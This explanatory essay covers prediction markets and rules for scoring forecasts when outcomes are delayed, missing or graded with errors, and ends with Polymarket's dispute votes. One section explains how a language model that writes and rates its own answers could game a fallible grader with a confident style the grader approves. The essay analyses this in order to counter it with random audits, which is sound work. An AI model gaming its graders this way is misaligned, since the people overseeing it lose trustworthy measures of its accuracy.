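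Markets where traders can get some of their money back early give better evidence that locked money matters. Some Polymarket questions with several candidates allow this. If there are three candidates, a trader who holds a "no" on A and a "no" on B can exchange them for a dollar and a "yes" on C. The exchange is fair because the two "no" contracts pay one dollar in total if A or B wins and two if C wins. With more candidates, a trader can free a larger share of her money, so the discount should shrink. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar in these markets than in ordinary ones, and closest in those with six or more candidates.

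### Paying interest on positions

A market can also pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket did so in September 2025. In February 2026, according to Maresca, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket paid 4%. Polymarket's rate applies only to selected long-dated markets, and Kalshi's can change. Maresca points out that the interest depends on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid. If a trader buys contracts for $500 and their price halves, the trader earns interest on $250.

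Few long-dated markets have settled since these payments began, so Maresca tested the idea by simulation. In each session, ten copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 traded contracts on an event whose true chance was either 5% or 95%. Each copy saw how often the event occurred in 200 random draws. It could put its $10,000 into the market, a safe asset that paid 4% a year, or a risky one that returned 10% a year on average. The event settled in either four days or two years, and positions either earned 4% interest or earned none. Maresca ran 100 sessions of each version.

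| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between the best offers to buy and sell, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The longer wait added only 0.7 percentage points of error, whereas Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted about 6. Paying interest removed about 83% of that extra error and brought most of the money back, but the gap between offers stayed wide.

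Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem, partly because people know less about distant events. But a lack of information doesn't by itself bias prices. It makes them less extreme, and events priced at 20 cents should still happen 20% of the time. The simulation may also understate the problem. Maresca dropped traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely entered the market in trial runs, but in real markets they may be the ones a long wait keeps away. The simulated traders could bet on only one question, while real traders can move their money to a market that settles sooner.

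Market data so far offer only weak evidence that paying interest improves prices. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, but the two markets differ in their users, fees and questions. They also warn that paying interest only on selected markets may make prices worse on the others. A trader can earn Polymarket's 4% almost without risk by holding both a yes and a no on the same question, since one of them always pays a dollar. She may then want a higher return from markets that pay no interest. Gebele and Matthes had not yet seen this effect clearly in the data.

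## Can forecasts be scored without waiting for the outcome?

Interest makes a long wait less costly for traders, but they still have to wait, and some questions never settle. An organiser can instead score each forecast against other people's forecasts as soon as those are in. This also helps when the event itself would prevent payment. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a global catastrophe, after which experts can't expect to be paid. If they were scored on the outcome, they would earn a reward only if the catastrophe didn't happen, so their best report would be a probability of zero.

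Scoring forecasters against each other creates new incentives to misreport. A small example helps to compare the schemes. Somebody draws a coin at random from a box of two, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Forecasters estimate the probability that it is the coin that favours heads, and nobody will ever reveal the answer. Each forecaster flips the coin once in private, so the estimate should be 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails. A forecaster who saw heads also thinks there is a 68% chance that another forecaster saw heads (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

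### Replacing the outcome with a proxy

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, put a stand-in for the outcome, which they call a proxy, into the ordinary Brier reward. For a report r and a proxy y, the forecaster gets

1 − (r − y)².

A forecaster scored against a proxy does best by reporting the average value she expects the proxy to take. The rule is therefore strictly proper exactly when the proxy equals the true probability p on average, even if it is far off on individual questions. The outcome itself is such a proxy, since it is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

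The most obvious proxy for the outcome is another person's forecast, but it doesn't work. In the coin example, a forecaster who saw heads expects an honest colleague to report 0.8 with probability 0.68 and 0.2 with probability 0.32. The average is 0.61, so she reports that instead of 0.8. If the colleague expects this, he also moves his report closer to 0.5, and then she should move hers further. The only equilibria are those in which both always report the same number, whatever they saw. The plain average of a large crowd doesn't help, because she expects that to be 0.61 too.

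Witkowski and colleagues instead used the extremized mean, which pushes the crowd's average m away from one half:

y = mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ).

They set a to 2, the value that had worked best in earlier data. With two forecasters, this happens to give the same probability as someone who had seen both flips would give, which is 0.94 after two heads and 0.5 after one head and one tail. A forecaster who saw heads expects this probability to average 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is her own belief. The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If both had watched the same flip, the average would need no adjustment and a should be 1.

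However, this proxy includes the forecaster's own report. If she claims certainty, she pulls the proxy towards her report and expects a score of 0.97, compared with 0.96 if she is honest. In a large crowd her influence is negligible. Witkowski and colleagues accept that any real proxy will be slightly biased, but they think forecasters are unlikely to know in which direction. A designer who knows how often a proxy errs can correct for its errors, as with a fallible grader.

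### Spotting good forecasters early

Witkowski and colleagues tested their rule on a year of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, covering 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They compared the 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they picked 30 questions at random and used the real outcomes to determine which forecaster was better. They then scored the pair on a separate set of questions, using either the outcomes or the proxy, and checked how often the same forecaster came out ahead.

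With 30 questions in the separate set, scoring by outcomes picked the original winner 71% of the time and scoring by the proxy 65%. Scores based on 30 outcomes are themselves unreliable. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that outcomes pick the better forecaster 82% of the time and the proxy 73%. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because it varies less. Scoring on a single outcome favours whichever forecaster gave the higher probability to what happened, even if she was overconfident.

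Scoring forecasts before their outcomes are known would help anyone who has to choose forecasters quickly. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones, which took the original Good Judgment Project nine months, and suggests proxy scores as a shortcut. But the forecasters in the test expected the project to score them on real outcomes. The result is evidence that a proxy can rank people who are trying to be accurate, but it provides little evidence about whether they would still try if the proxy determined their pay. Lehmann makes this objection to many studies that apply such formulas to old forecasts.

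### Predicting the other team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with

(r − M)²,

where M is the median forecast of the other team. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommends the method for risks to humanity's survival, where accurate feedback comes slowly or never.

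The method relies on each forecaster believing that the other team will work hard and come close to the truth. If she thinks the others are too optimistic, she does best to be too optimistic as well. Private information is also a problem. In the coin example, if members of a large team don't share their flips, their median will be 0.8 or 0.2. Someone on the other team who saw heads expects that median to average 0.68, so she reports 0.68. If each team pools its flips, both will be nearly certain which coin it is, and the problem disappears. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

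In one example of the danger of coordination, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everybody says zero, nobody gains by doing more work, since a different answer would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always works hard, even if they don't know which one, and believe that careful work leads everybody to the same figure, their only good choice is to work hard too.

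The proof uses a prize that is won only if everybody matches. Under the median rule, by contrast, one diligent person in a team of twelve barely moves the median, so forecasters would have to believe most of the other team is diligent. Choosing people with strong track records makes this belief more plausible. Karger and colleagues also suggest hiding who is on which team, so friends can't agree on answers.

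One advantage of reciprocal scoring over decision markets is that nobody has to carry out a policy to score forecasts about it. An organiser can therefore ask directly what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how eleven Covid-19 policies and two combinations of policies would change the number of American deaths. According to Lehmann, the two teams' median forecasts were fairly similar, and they varied widely from policy to policy. This agreement doesn't prove the teams were right, since both may have made the same mistakes.

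### An experiment with a control group

Karger and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment using questions whose outcomes became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and oil prices. One group knew that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. A second group competed for the same prizes by trying to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in an earlier tournament. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery.

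The table shows squared errors, scaled so the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower numbers are better. The first row covers only each person's middle estimate, and the second also covers the high and low estimates.

| Median result | Lottery | Scored on outcomes | Scored on the panel | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the middle estimate | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.87 |
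| Error of the whole range | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.82 |
| Minutes spent | 37 | 41 | 44 | 135 |

Both incentives improved accuracy, and they worked equally well for the middle estimate. For the full range, people scored on outcomes did somewhat better than people scored on the panel (p = 0.03).

Lehmann points out that the experiment didn't test the method as Karger and colleagues describe it, with two equal teams predicting each other. Instead, amateurs predicted the answers of experts, who were themselves competing on real outcomes. An amateur may well assume that the experts are closer to the truth than she is, which gives her a good reason to report her best guess. She also couldn't coordinate with the experts on an easy answer. It is still unknown whether skilled forecasters would behave as well when each team's pay depends on the other's answers.

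### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks people what they saw and leaves the calculation to the scorer. He has to know the starting probabilities and how each observation should change them. In the coin example, each person says "heads" or "tails". If she says heads, the scorer enters a forecast of 0.68 that another person, chosen at random, will also say heads. If she says tails, he enters 0.32. He then pays her

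1 − (forecast − x)²,

where x is 1 if the other person says heads and 0 otherwise. If the others are honest, a person who saw heads expects 0.78 from saying so and 0.65 from saying tails. The scorer can then work out the probability from all the answers.

But if everybody says heads regardless of what they saw, everybody gets 0.90, which is more than they would get by being honest. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes the need to know the starting probabilities by also asking people to predict how others will answer. Under this method, too, people can answer dishonestly in ways that score at least as well as honesty.

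This happened in a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao and others that Lehmann describes. Online workers played a simple version of peer prediction many times, and the researchers showed them what each combination of answers would pay. The workers soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more. A control group on fixed pay was honest more often. The set-up favoured fixed pay because coordination was easy and telling the truth took no work. In a task that needs research, people on fixed pay might not do the research.

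If people answer many questions, a scorer can remove the reward for empty agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh showed in 2013. The scorer rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts the agreement between answers to different questions. With a new coin for each question, honest people agree on the same coin 68% of the time and on different coins 50% of the time, so they earn 0.18 on average. If everybody always says heads, they agree 100% of the time on both the same coin and different coins, so they earn nothing. Honesty then earns the most, provided that each person expects the others to be honest. But if everybody swapped heads and tails in their answers, they would earn the same as honest people. Lehmann notes that even designs built to prevent collusion can't detect this.

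### Markets that settle themselves

Forecasts about a single question need another approach. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which forecasters take turns. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and states a new probability. After every forecast, a random draw ends the market with a fixed small probability. The last forecast, f, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the probability from m to r receives

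f · ln(r/m) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)).

A standard market that uses the logarithmic rule would pay this amount on average if the event had probability f. Srinivasan and colleagues call the last forecaster the reference agent, and the formula uses cross-entropy. The last k forecasters get a flat fee instead. For example, if k = 5 and the market has a 4% chance of ending after each forecast, it has 25 forecasters on average, and each has an 82% chance of being paid by the formula. No forecaster knows in advance that she will be the last, so even the reference agent has a reason to be careful.

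The formula is linear in f, so the forecaster needs to consider only the average final forecast she expects. Suppose she saw heads and honestly reports 0.8. The final forecaster has read her report, so he knows everything she knew, and he also knows what later flips showed. She can't predict which way those flips will move the forecast, because if she could, she would already have changed her own. She therefore expects the final forecast to average 0.8, and by the usual argument for the logarithmic rule, her best report is 0.8. Unlike the colleague who hadn't seen her flip, the final forecaster gives her no reason to hedge.

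A forecaster can also mislead a later forecaster who reads her report. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 0.5 and the first forecaster's information could lead her to either 0.49 or 0.99. Suppose she believes 0.49, and the only person after her knows almost nothing and will copy whatever she reports. She scores −0.69 if she is honest and about −0.06 if she claims 0.99, because a confident forecast that the next person confirms scores higher than an uncertain one.

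The lie works only if the final forecaster relies on her. If he learns the answer almost for certain from others, she expects his forecast to average 0.49, and claiming 0.99 would score −2.35 on average. This is why the market uses the formula only for people with at least k forecasters after them. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that a lie's influence shrinks by at least a constant factor with each informed forecaster who follows. By their bound, 21 later flips keep a lie from moving the expected final forecast more than one percentage point from her belief. With coins that land heads 60% and 40% of the time, people learn less from each flip, and the bound requires 149 flips.

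The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly, are neutral toward risk and know that all this is true of the others. Each forecaster must also have some information that is independent of the others' once the answer is known. People who have all read the same newspaper article would break that condition. Srinivasan and colleagues leave modeling the effort and expense of gathering information to future work.

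The forecasters could still coordinate by all repeating 0.5, but they would then receive nothing because none of them moved the forecast. The table compares this scheme with the others in the coin example.

| What the payment depends on | Average if everybody is honest | Average if everybody gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from another person's forecast | 0.88 | 1 |
| Peer prediction, one question | 0.78 | 0.90 |
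| Agreement on the same coin minus agreement on different coins | 0.18 | 0 |
| Self-resolving market, for the second forecaster | 0.13 | 0 |

The market makes empty agreement unattractive but doesn't rule it out. A forecaster who saw heads and is sure everyone after her will report 0.5 would lose 0.22 by reporting 0.8. The first forecaster could also gain by moving the probability to 0.9 if everyone copied her.

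The organiser could pay people sooner by scoring each forecaster against the one who comes a fixed number of turns later, but this is much worse. If that number is even, people can alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1. Each then reverses the previous forecast and agrees perfectly with the later one, so the formula pays all of them an infinite amount. When everyone is scored against a single final forecast, the payments largely cancel, and in a market that starts at 0.5 they add up to at most 0.69, plus the flat fees.

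### Do people respond to these payments?

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty without an outcome and concluded that nobody should use them in science, policy or business yet, because the evidence for them is "sparse and weak". Most are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate.

Many experiments avoided this difficulty by telling participants that honest answers would earn the most, without saying how. In studies by Weaver and Prelec, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Those who were told that the truth serum rewarded honesty claimed to recognise fewer invented names, even when they also earned money for each name they claimed. Such results show that the statement works, whatever the scoring formula. The statement may also be false, since honesty earns the most only if the others are honest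 too. One of these experiments omitted the statement and only showed people their scores, and their answers still became more accurate as the survey went on.

Two small studies have tested markets that settle on their own closing price, both using simpler market designs than that of Srinivasan and colleagues. In a 2020 experiment by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, traders with play money estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and the self-settling market was as accurate as an ordinary one. Few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have noticed how the two markets differed. In a 2012 study with 78 people, self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions they did no better than guessing, so the traders may have had little information to reveal.

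Lehmann also covers two studies from 2025. Atanasov and colleagues reported that, compared with no incentive, proxy scores made people's forecasts of unlikely events more accurate, by about as much as the Brier score did. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained to participants how they would be paid. Participants had to work out which of two boxes the experimenter had chosen, and could do an unpaid chore to see a marble drawn from it. Those paid for the right answer did the most chores, followed by those who bet on other people's answers, then those on fixed pay. People who did more chores were more accurate.

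In a second study by the same researchers, participants reported understanding less under the betting scheme. In separate work, a very similar scheme had no effect on honesty. Lehmann argues that researchers should compare all these schemes with just asking people what they think, since organisers do that now when they can't check the answer.

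## What if the grader makes mistakes?

We can score forecasters against each other when nobody records the outcome. More often, somebody records it but sometimes gets it wrong. For example, a newspaper may misreport a result, voters may settle a prediction market incorrectly, or a language model grading answers may accept a wrong one.

Suppose the grader marks a false claim true with probability A, its false positive rate, and marks a true claim false with probability B, its false negative rate. Assume for now that nothing except the truth of the claim affects these chances. A forecaster who believes a claim with probability p then expects the grader to mark it true with probability

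p(1 − B) + (1 − p)A = A + (1 − A − B)p.

A forecaster's score depends on the grader's mark, not on the truth, so under a strictly proper rule her best report is her probability that the grader will mark the event as having happened.

If A = 0.10 and B = 0.05, the formula becomes 0.10 + 0.85p. A forecaster who believes 0.9 reports 0.865, and one who believes 0.1 reports 0.185. Beliefs of 1 and 0 lead to reports of 0.95 and 0.10. Reports move from the forecaster's belief towards A/(A + B), which is two thirds here, so only a forecaster who believes exactly two thirds reports her belief unchanged.

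A forecaster gains little by adjusting her report for the grader's mistakes. Suppose the reward is 1 − (r − z)², where r is her report and z is the grader's mark, 1 for true and 0 for false. If she thinks a claim has a 0.9 chance of being true and a 0.865 chance of being marked true, she expects 0.8820 from reporting 0.9 and 0.8832 from reporting 0.865. A person may not bother to adjust for a thousandth of a point, but a program that learns from many thousands of scores may well learn to report 0.865.

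### Calibrated to the grader

A forecaster is calibrated if the claims she calls 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time, and likewise for every other number she uses. Suppose she thinks each of 1,000 claims is 90% likely to be true but reports 86.5%, and 900 of them are true. The grader marks 855 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones as true, or 865 in total. A chart of her reports against the grader's marks would show a perfect match, even though 90% of the claims are true.

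An honest colleague with the same beliefs looks worse. When she says 90%, the grader marks only 86.5% of her claims true, and when she says 10%, the grader marks 18.5% true. On the chart she looks overconfident at both ends, and if her employer asks her to correct this, she will learn to copy the grader's errors. More marks from the same grader can't reveal the problem, because the same errors affect every point on the chart, so the employer needs marks from a better grader.

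A reader who knows A and B can recover the belief from an adjusted report using p = (r − A)/(1 − A − B). For a report of 0.865, this gives (0.865 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.9. But the reader also has to know that the forecaster adjusted, because applying the formula to an honest report of 0.9 gives 0.94.

### A score that cancels the errors

The scorer can instead change the scores so that honesty is best again. He needs two numbers for each report: u, which he pays if the grader marks the claim true, and v, which he pays if the grader marks it false. He wants true claims to earn S(r, 1) on average and false claims to earn S(r, 0), as they would with a perfect grader:

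(1 − B)u + Bv = S(r, 1)

Au + (1 − A)v = S(r, 0).

Solving these equations gives

u = [(1 − A) · S(r, 1) − B · S(r, 0)] / (1 − A − B)

v = [(1 − B) · S(r, 0) − A · S(r, 1)] / (1 − A − B).

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen adapted this formula from research on how to train programs on mislabelled data. They call the result a surrogate score. Its average equals the true score for every report, so any strictly proper rule stays strictly proper.

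Under the Brier reward, a report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false. With A = 0.10 and B = 0.05, u is 1.037 and v is 0.096. A true claim then earns 0.95 × 1.037 + 0.05 × 0.096 = 0.99 on average, and a false one earns 0.10 × 1.037 + 0.90 × 0.096 = 0.19. The table shows the forecaster's expected reward.

| Belief | Report | Ordinary score against the marks | Surrogate score |
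|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8820 | 0.9100 |
| 0.9 | 0.865 | 0.8832 | 0.9088 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8420 | 0.9100 |
| 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.8492 | 0.9028 |

It is easier to see why this works for the Brier reward. The scorer counts a mark of true as an outcome of 1.06 instead of 1, and a mark of false as −0.12 instead of 0. These corrected outcomes average 1 over true claims and 0 over false ones.

### When the grader is close to useless

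The formula fails when A + B = 1, because it then divides by zero. Such a grader is equally likely to mark a true claim and a false claim as true, since 1 − B = A, so its marks contain no information that any scoring formula could use. Examples are a grader that tosses a coin (A = B = 0.5) and one that approves everything (A = 1 and B = 0). If A + B is above 1, the grader is more likely to mark a false claim as true than a true one, and the formula still works because it effectively reverses the marks.

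As A + B approaches 1, surrogate scores become erratic. If Q is the chance that the grader marks a claim true, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the score for a fixed report is

Q(1 − Q) × (S(r, 1) − S(r, 0))² / (1 − A − B)².

The table applies this to a forecaster who always reports 0.9 and is right nine times in ten.

| Error rates A and B | Standard deviation of a score | Forecasts needed to measure the average to within about 0.1 |
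|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.24 | 23 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.32 | 41 |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.58 | 137 |
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 1.97 | 1,560 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 3.99 | 6,360 |

A scorer who wants to avoid extreme payments can use the repair that Brehmer and Gneiting proposed for other flawed rules. When the forecaster reports 0.9, he scores her as if she had reported 0.865. Every score then stays between 0 and 1, and honest reporting is still her best strategy. But the expected penalty for lying is (1 − A − B)² times what it would be with a perfect grader, or a twenty-fifth if both error rates are 0.4.

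### Measuring the errors with a trusted sample

The scorer has to know A and B. The scorer can find them directly by having reliable people check a sample of claims and comparing their answers with the grader's marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this for language models that judge other models' answers, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Developers often report the share of answers the judge approves as if it were the judged model's accuracy.

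Suppose people find 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge approves 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. Then B is about 0.10 and A is about 0.30. If the judge approves 60% of a much larger test set, the model's true accuracy is about

(0.60 − A)/(1 − A − B) = 0.30/0.60 = 50%.

The same calculation recovers a belief from an adjusted report. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. With these numbers, the judge's approval rate is too high when accuracy is below 75% and too low when accuracy is above 75%.

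The 200 labels give only rough estimates of A and B. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 59% for the model's accuracy, and having the judge mark more answers can't narrow it. The same uncertainty affects surrogate scores. If a grader's true A is 0.10, the estimate from a sample of 100 false claims will often fall anywhere between 0.04 and 0.16. If the scorer uses 0.10 when A is really 0.15, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 gets her best expected score by reporting 0.15. That is still closer to her belief than the 0.23 she would report without any correction.

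Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They treated the votes as the truth, used the language model GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and took a tenth of the votes as the trusted sample. The correction brought the estimated win rate closer to the true one for all six models they studied. The confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

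They also asked whether it would be better to ignore the judge and calculate accuracy from the human labels alone. When half the answers are right and the judge errs equally often on right and wrong ones, the judge has to be correct at least 85% of the time to be worth using. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier test. Similarly, an employer with a few trusted labels could ignore the grader and use them to score a random sample of forecasts directly.

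Working with A and B helps because they can stay the same when the mix of claims changes. A simpler correction would subtract the ten-point gap between the judge's 60% and the true 50% in the sample. If A and B stay the same but 90% of the answers in a new test set are right, the judge approves 84% of all the answers. Subtracting ten points gives 74%, while the formula with A and B gives the correct 90%.

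### Measuring the errors without any trusted answers

Liu and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rates from the forecasts themselves. For each question, the scorer picks another forecaster at random and turns her probability into a mark by a weighted coin toss, so that a forecast of 70% becomes "true" 70% of the time. The scorer uses this mark in place of the grader's. With at least three forecasters on each question and many similar questions, the scorer can estimate how often such marks are wrong from how often different forecasters' marks agree.

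Suppose a single mark is "true" on 60% of questions, two marks are both "true" on 42%, and three are all "true" on 31.8%. If P is the share of claims that really are true, then

P(1 − B) + (1 − P)A = 0.60

P(1 − B)² + (1 − P)A² = 0.42

P(1 − B)³ + (1 − P)A³ = 0.318.

One solution is P = 0.6, A = 0.3 and B = 0.2. The only other solution is its mirror image, in which 40% of claims are true and people mostly report the opposite of what they believe. The scorer therefore needs to know whether more than half the claims are true. A fourth forecaster adds another equation but no new information.

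If everybody always answers "true", all three shares are 100%. The solution then has A + B = 1, and the scorer awards nothing. Liu and colleagues proved that, with enough questions and forecasters, honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that each person treats all questions the same way and the others' answers carry some information.

The method also works only if people's mistakes are independent given the true answer. If they all copy a website that is wrong on a fifth of the questions, their marks always agree, and the equations give error rates of zero.

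Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, tested the method on seven sets of questions that people had already answered. For questions on US state capitals and art prices, the estimated error rates were within eight percentage points of the real ones. For general knowledge questions, the marks were nearly useless. The real error rates were 0.49 for B and 0.45 for A, but the estimates were 0.35 and 0.31. If an organiser had used these estimates to pay people, someone certain that a statement was true would have maximised their expected payment by reporting 59%. Estimates for questions on skin lesions were too low by a similar amount. The participants' estimated Brier scores were typically off by 0.04 to 0.14.

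The method did better on a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical events, where the estimated scores roughly matched the true ones. Liu and colleagues later reported that, across 14 sets of forecasts, surrogate scores reflected people's true accuracy better than other schemes that work without outcomes. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) argues that these experiments do little to distinguish between the rival schemes. The experiments also have the same limitation as the test of proxy scores, because nobody paid the participants by this formula.

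### Prizes before the results

A project called Replication Markets paid people this way. In 2019 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, started a programme to rate the credibility of about 3,000 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Other scientists would repeat only about 100 of the studies with new data and test about 150 more on existing data, and the results would take a year. In *Replication Markets*, Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe how they asked volunteers to estimate the chance that each claim would replicate. Each month they ranked people by surrogate score on each of 30 batches of claims and gave prizes to the best.

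Participation rose after the prizes began, but prompt prizes might have had that effect under any scoring formula. The team also averaged the survey answers, giving more weight to people with high surrogate scores, and found that the averages correlated strongly with prices in a market on the same claims. Markets like these had correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 104 replications in four earlier projects. But the survey and the market drew on the same pool of volunteers, who may have shared the same mistakes. The team acknowledges that, without the results, it can't say much about whether it found the best experts.

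The project asked whether a replication would succeed, not whether the original finding was true. A replication can fail by chance even when the finding is true, but that isn't a grading error under this question. When the question is about the grader's verdict, honest reporting is the best strategy without any correction. A reader who cares about the finding itself has to allow for errors in the replication.

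### When some questions are harder to grade

So far A and B have been the same for every claim. Suppose instead that the grader has A = 0.02 and B = 0.02 on simple claims, and A = 0.18 and B = 0.08 on technical ones. If half of the true claims and half of the false claims are technical, the averages are 0.10 and 0.05. A scorer who calculates surrogate scores from these averages will get the following reports.

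| Belief | Best report, simple claim | Best report, technical claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The two reports for each belief average to that belief, so the correction looks right overall but is wrong for every claim in the table. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, then correcting within each group. This multiplies the number of trusted labels needed and helps only with differences that someone has thought to measure.

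A forecaster may also know which mistakes the grader is likely to make. Suppose she is certain that a claim is false but thinks there is an 80% chance that the grader will mark it true, because it is a popular myth. Even if the average error rates of 0.10 and 0.05 are right, her best report under the surrogate score is (0.80 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 82%. The proof that surrogate scores reward honesty assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, nothing else the forecaster knows helps predict the grader's mistakes.

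### When the forecaster writes the answer

The problem is worse if the forecaster also writes the answer being graded, as language models do when they answer a question and state their confidence. She can then influence the error rates through her wording. Suppose a polished, confident style raises A from 0.10 to 0.30 and lowers B from 0.05 to 0.02. If she thinks her answer has a 50% chance of being right, the chance of approval rises from 0.525 to 0.64. With the ordinary Brier reward, her best report rises by the same amount, and her expected score rises from 0.751 to 0.770.

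A surrogate score based on the old error rates doesn't prevent this. The polished style raises her expected score from 0.750 to 0.768, and her best report is still about 0.64. If the developer also pays her for each approved answer, she has a second, larger reason to use the style.

A score for confidence alone rewards her for making the grader's mark predictable, whether or not the grader approves her answer. If she thinks her answer has only a 10% chance of being right, the polished style lowers her expected score from 0.849 to 0.767, so she does better by using plain wording and reporting low confidence. In the worst case, the grader always approves a certain style, and she can use it to get a perfect score by stating 100% confidence every time, however often she is wrong.

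Measuring the error rates of the new style fixes the scores only until she finds another one. Random checks by a trusted person do better, because they require no assumption about how the grader errs. The scorer pays everybody according to the grader's mark z. For a randomly chosen share c of the answers, he finds out the truth x and adds

(S(r, x) − S(r, z)) / c.

On average she then receives S(r, x), whatever style she uses. This is the audit payment with the grader's score as the baseline. Suppose the scorer checks 5% of answers, and a forecaster who is right half the time uses a style the grader always approves and claims 100% confidence. She gets −19 when a check finds her answer wrong and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. Reporting 50% would earn her 0.75.

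Even with a fallible grader, these payments vary less. For the forecaster who always says 0.9 and is right nine times in ten, the standard deviation is 0.85 if A = 0.10 and B = 0.05, compared with 1.07 when the baseline was her own expected score. But the scorer must still be able to collect large fines, and he needs trusted labels for as long as the scheme runs.

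## Who decides how a prediction market resolves, and what do traders then forecast?

Prediction markets have graders too, because somebody has to declare which contracts pay. According to Polymarket's documentation, any user who puts up a bond, typically $750, can propose an outcome once it seems clear. Other users then have two hours to object. If nobody does, the contract settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone who objects must put up an equal bond, and a second round begins with a new proposal.

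If somebody also objects to the second proposal, the decision passes to UMA, an outside service whose users hold a cryptocurrency token of the same name. The token holders argue on Discord for a day or two and then vote for about two days. A contract that goes to a vote takes four to six days to settle. According to The Wall Street Journal, which analysed these votes in May 2026, each holder's vote counts in proportion to her tokens, and those who vote with the minority pay a financial penalty.

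The bond is small compared with some of the bets. Suppose a trader holds contracts that will pay $100,000 if a false proposal goes through and nothing otherwise. If she makes the proposal herself, she profits on average if the chance that nobody objects is above about 0.75%. The main protection is therefore the traders on the other side, who would lose money if the proposal went through and have two hours to notice it.

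Kalshi resolves disputes itself, as most prediction-market companies do. Polymarket's staff did the same in its early years. UMA, whose token holders vote on disputes, took over in early 2022, around the time Polymarket settled a US regulator's allegations of rule violations. Relying on this scattered group of token holders helped Polymarket argue that it was based offshore and beyond the reach of US regulation. Polymarket disclaims responsibility for disputes in its terms of use, but it still writes the rules of each contract, issues "clarifications" during trading, and has occasionally overruled a vote.

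### Forecasting the ruling

Under either system, a trader's payment depends on the ruling, so a contract is worth the probability that whoever decides will rule yes. As with any fallible grader, this can differ from the probability of the event. Garrick Wilhelm, whom the Journal interviewed, bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government. UMA token holders cast 87% of their votes for the view that this truce covered Hezbollah, so Wilhelm lost his bet.

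According to 杨's *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, trading stays open during a dispute, so people can bet on the vote itself. A trader who thinks the right answer is probably no, but that the voters have a 90% chance of saying yes, should pay up to 90 cents for a yes share. Adding traders doesn't bring the price closer to the right answer, because they are all paid on the same ruling.

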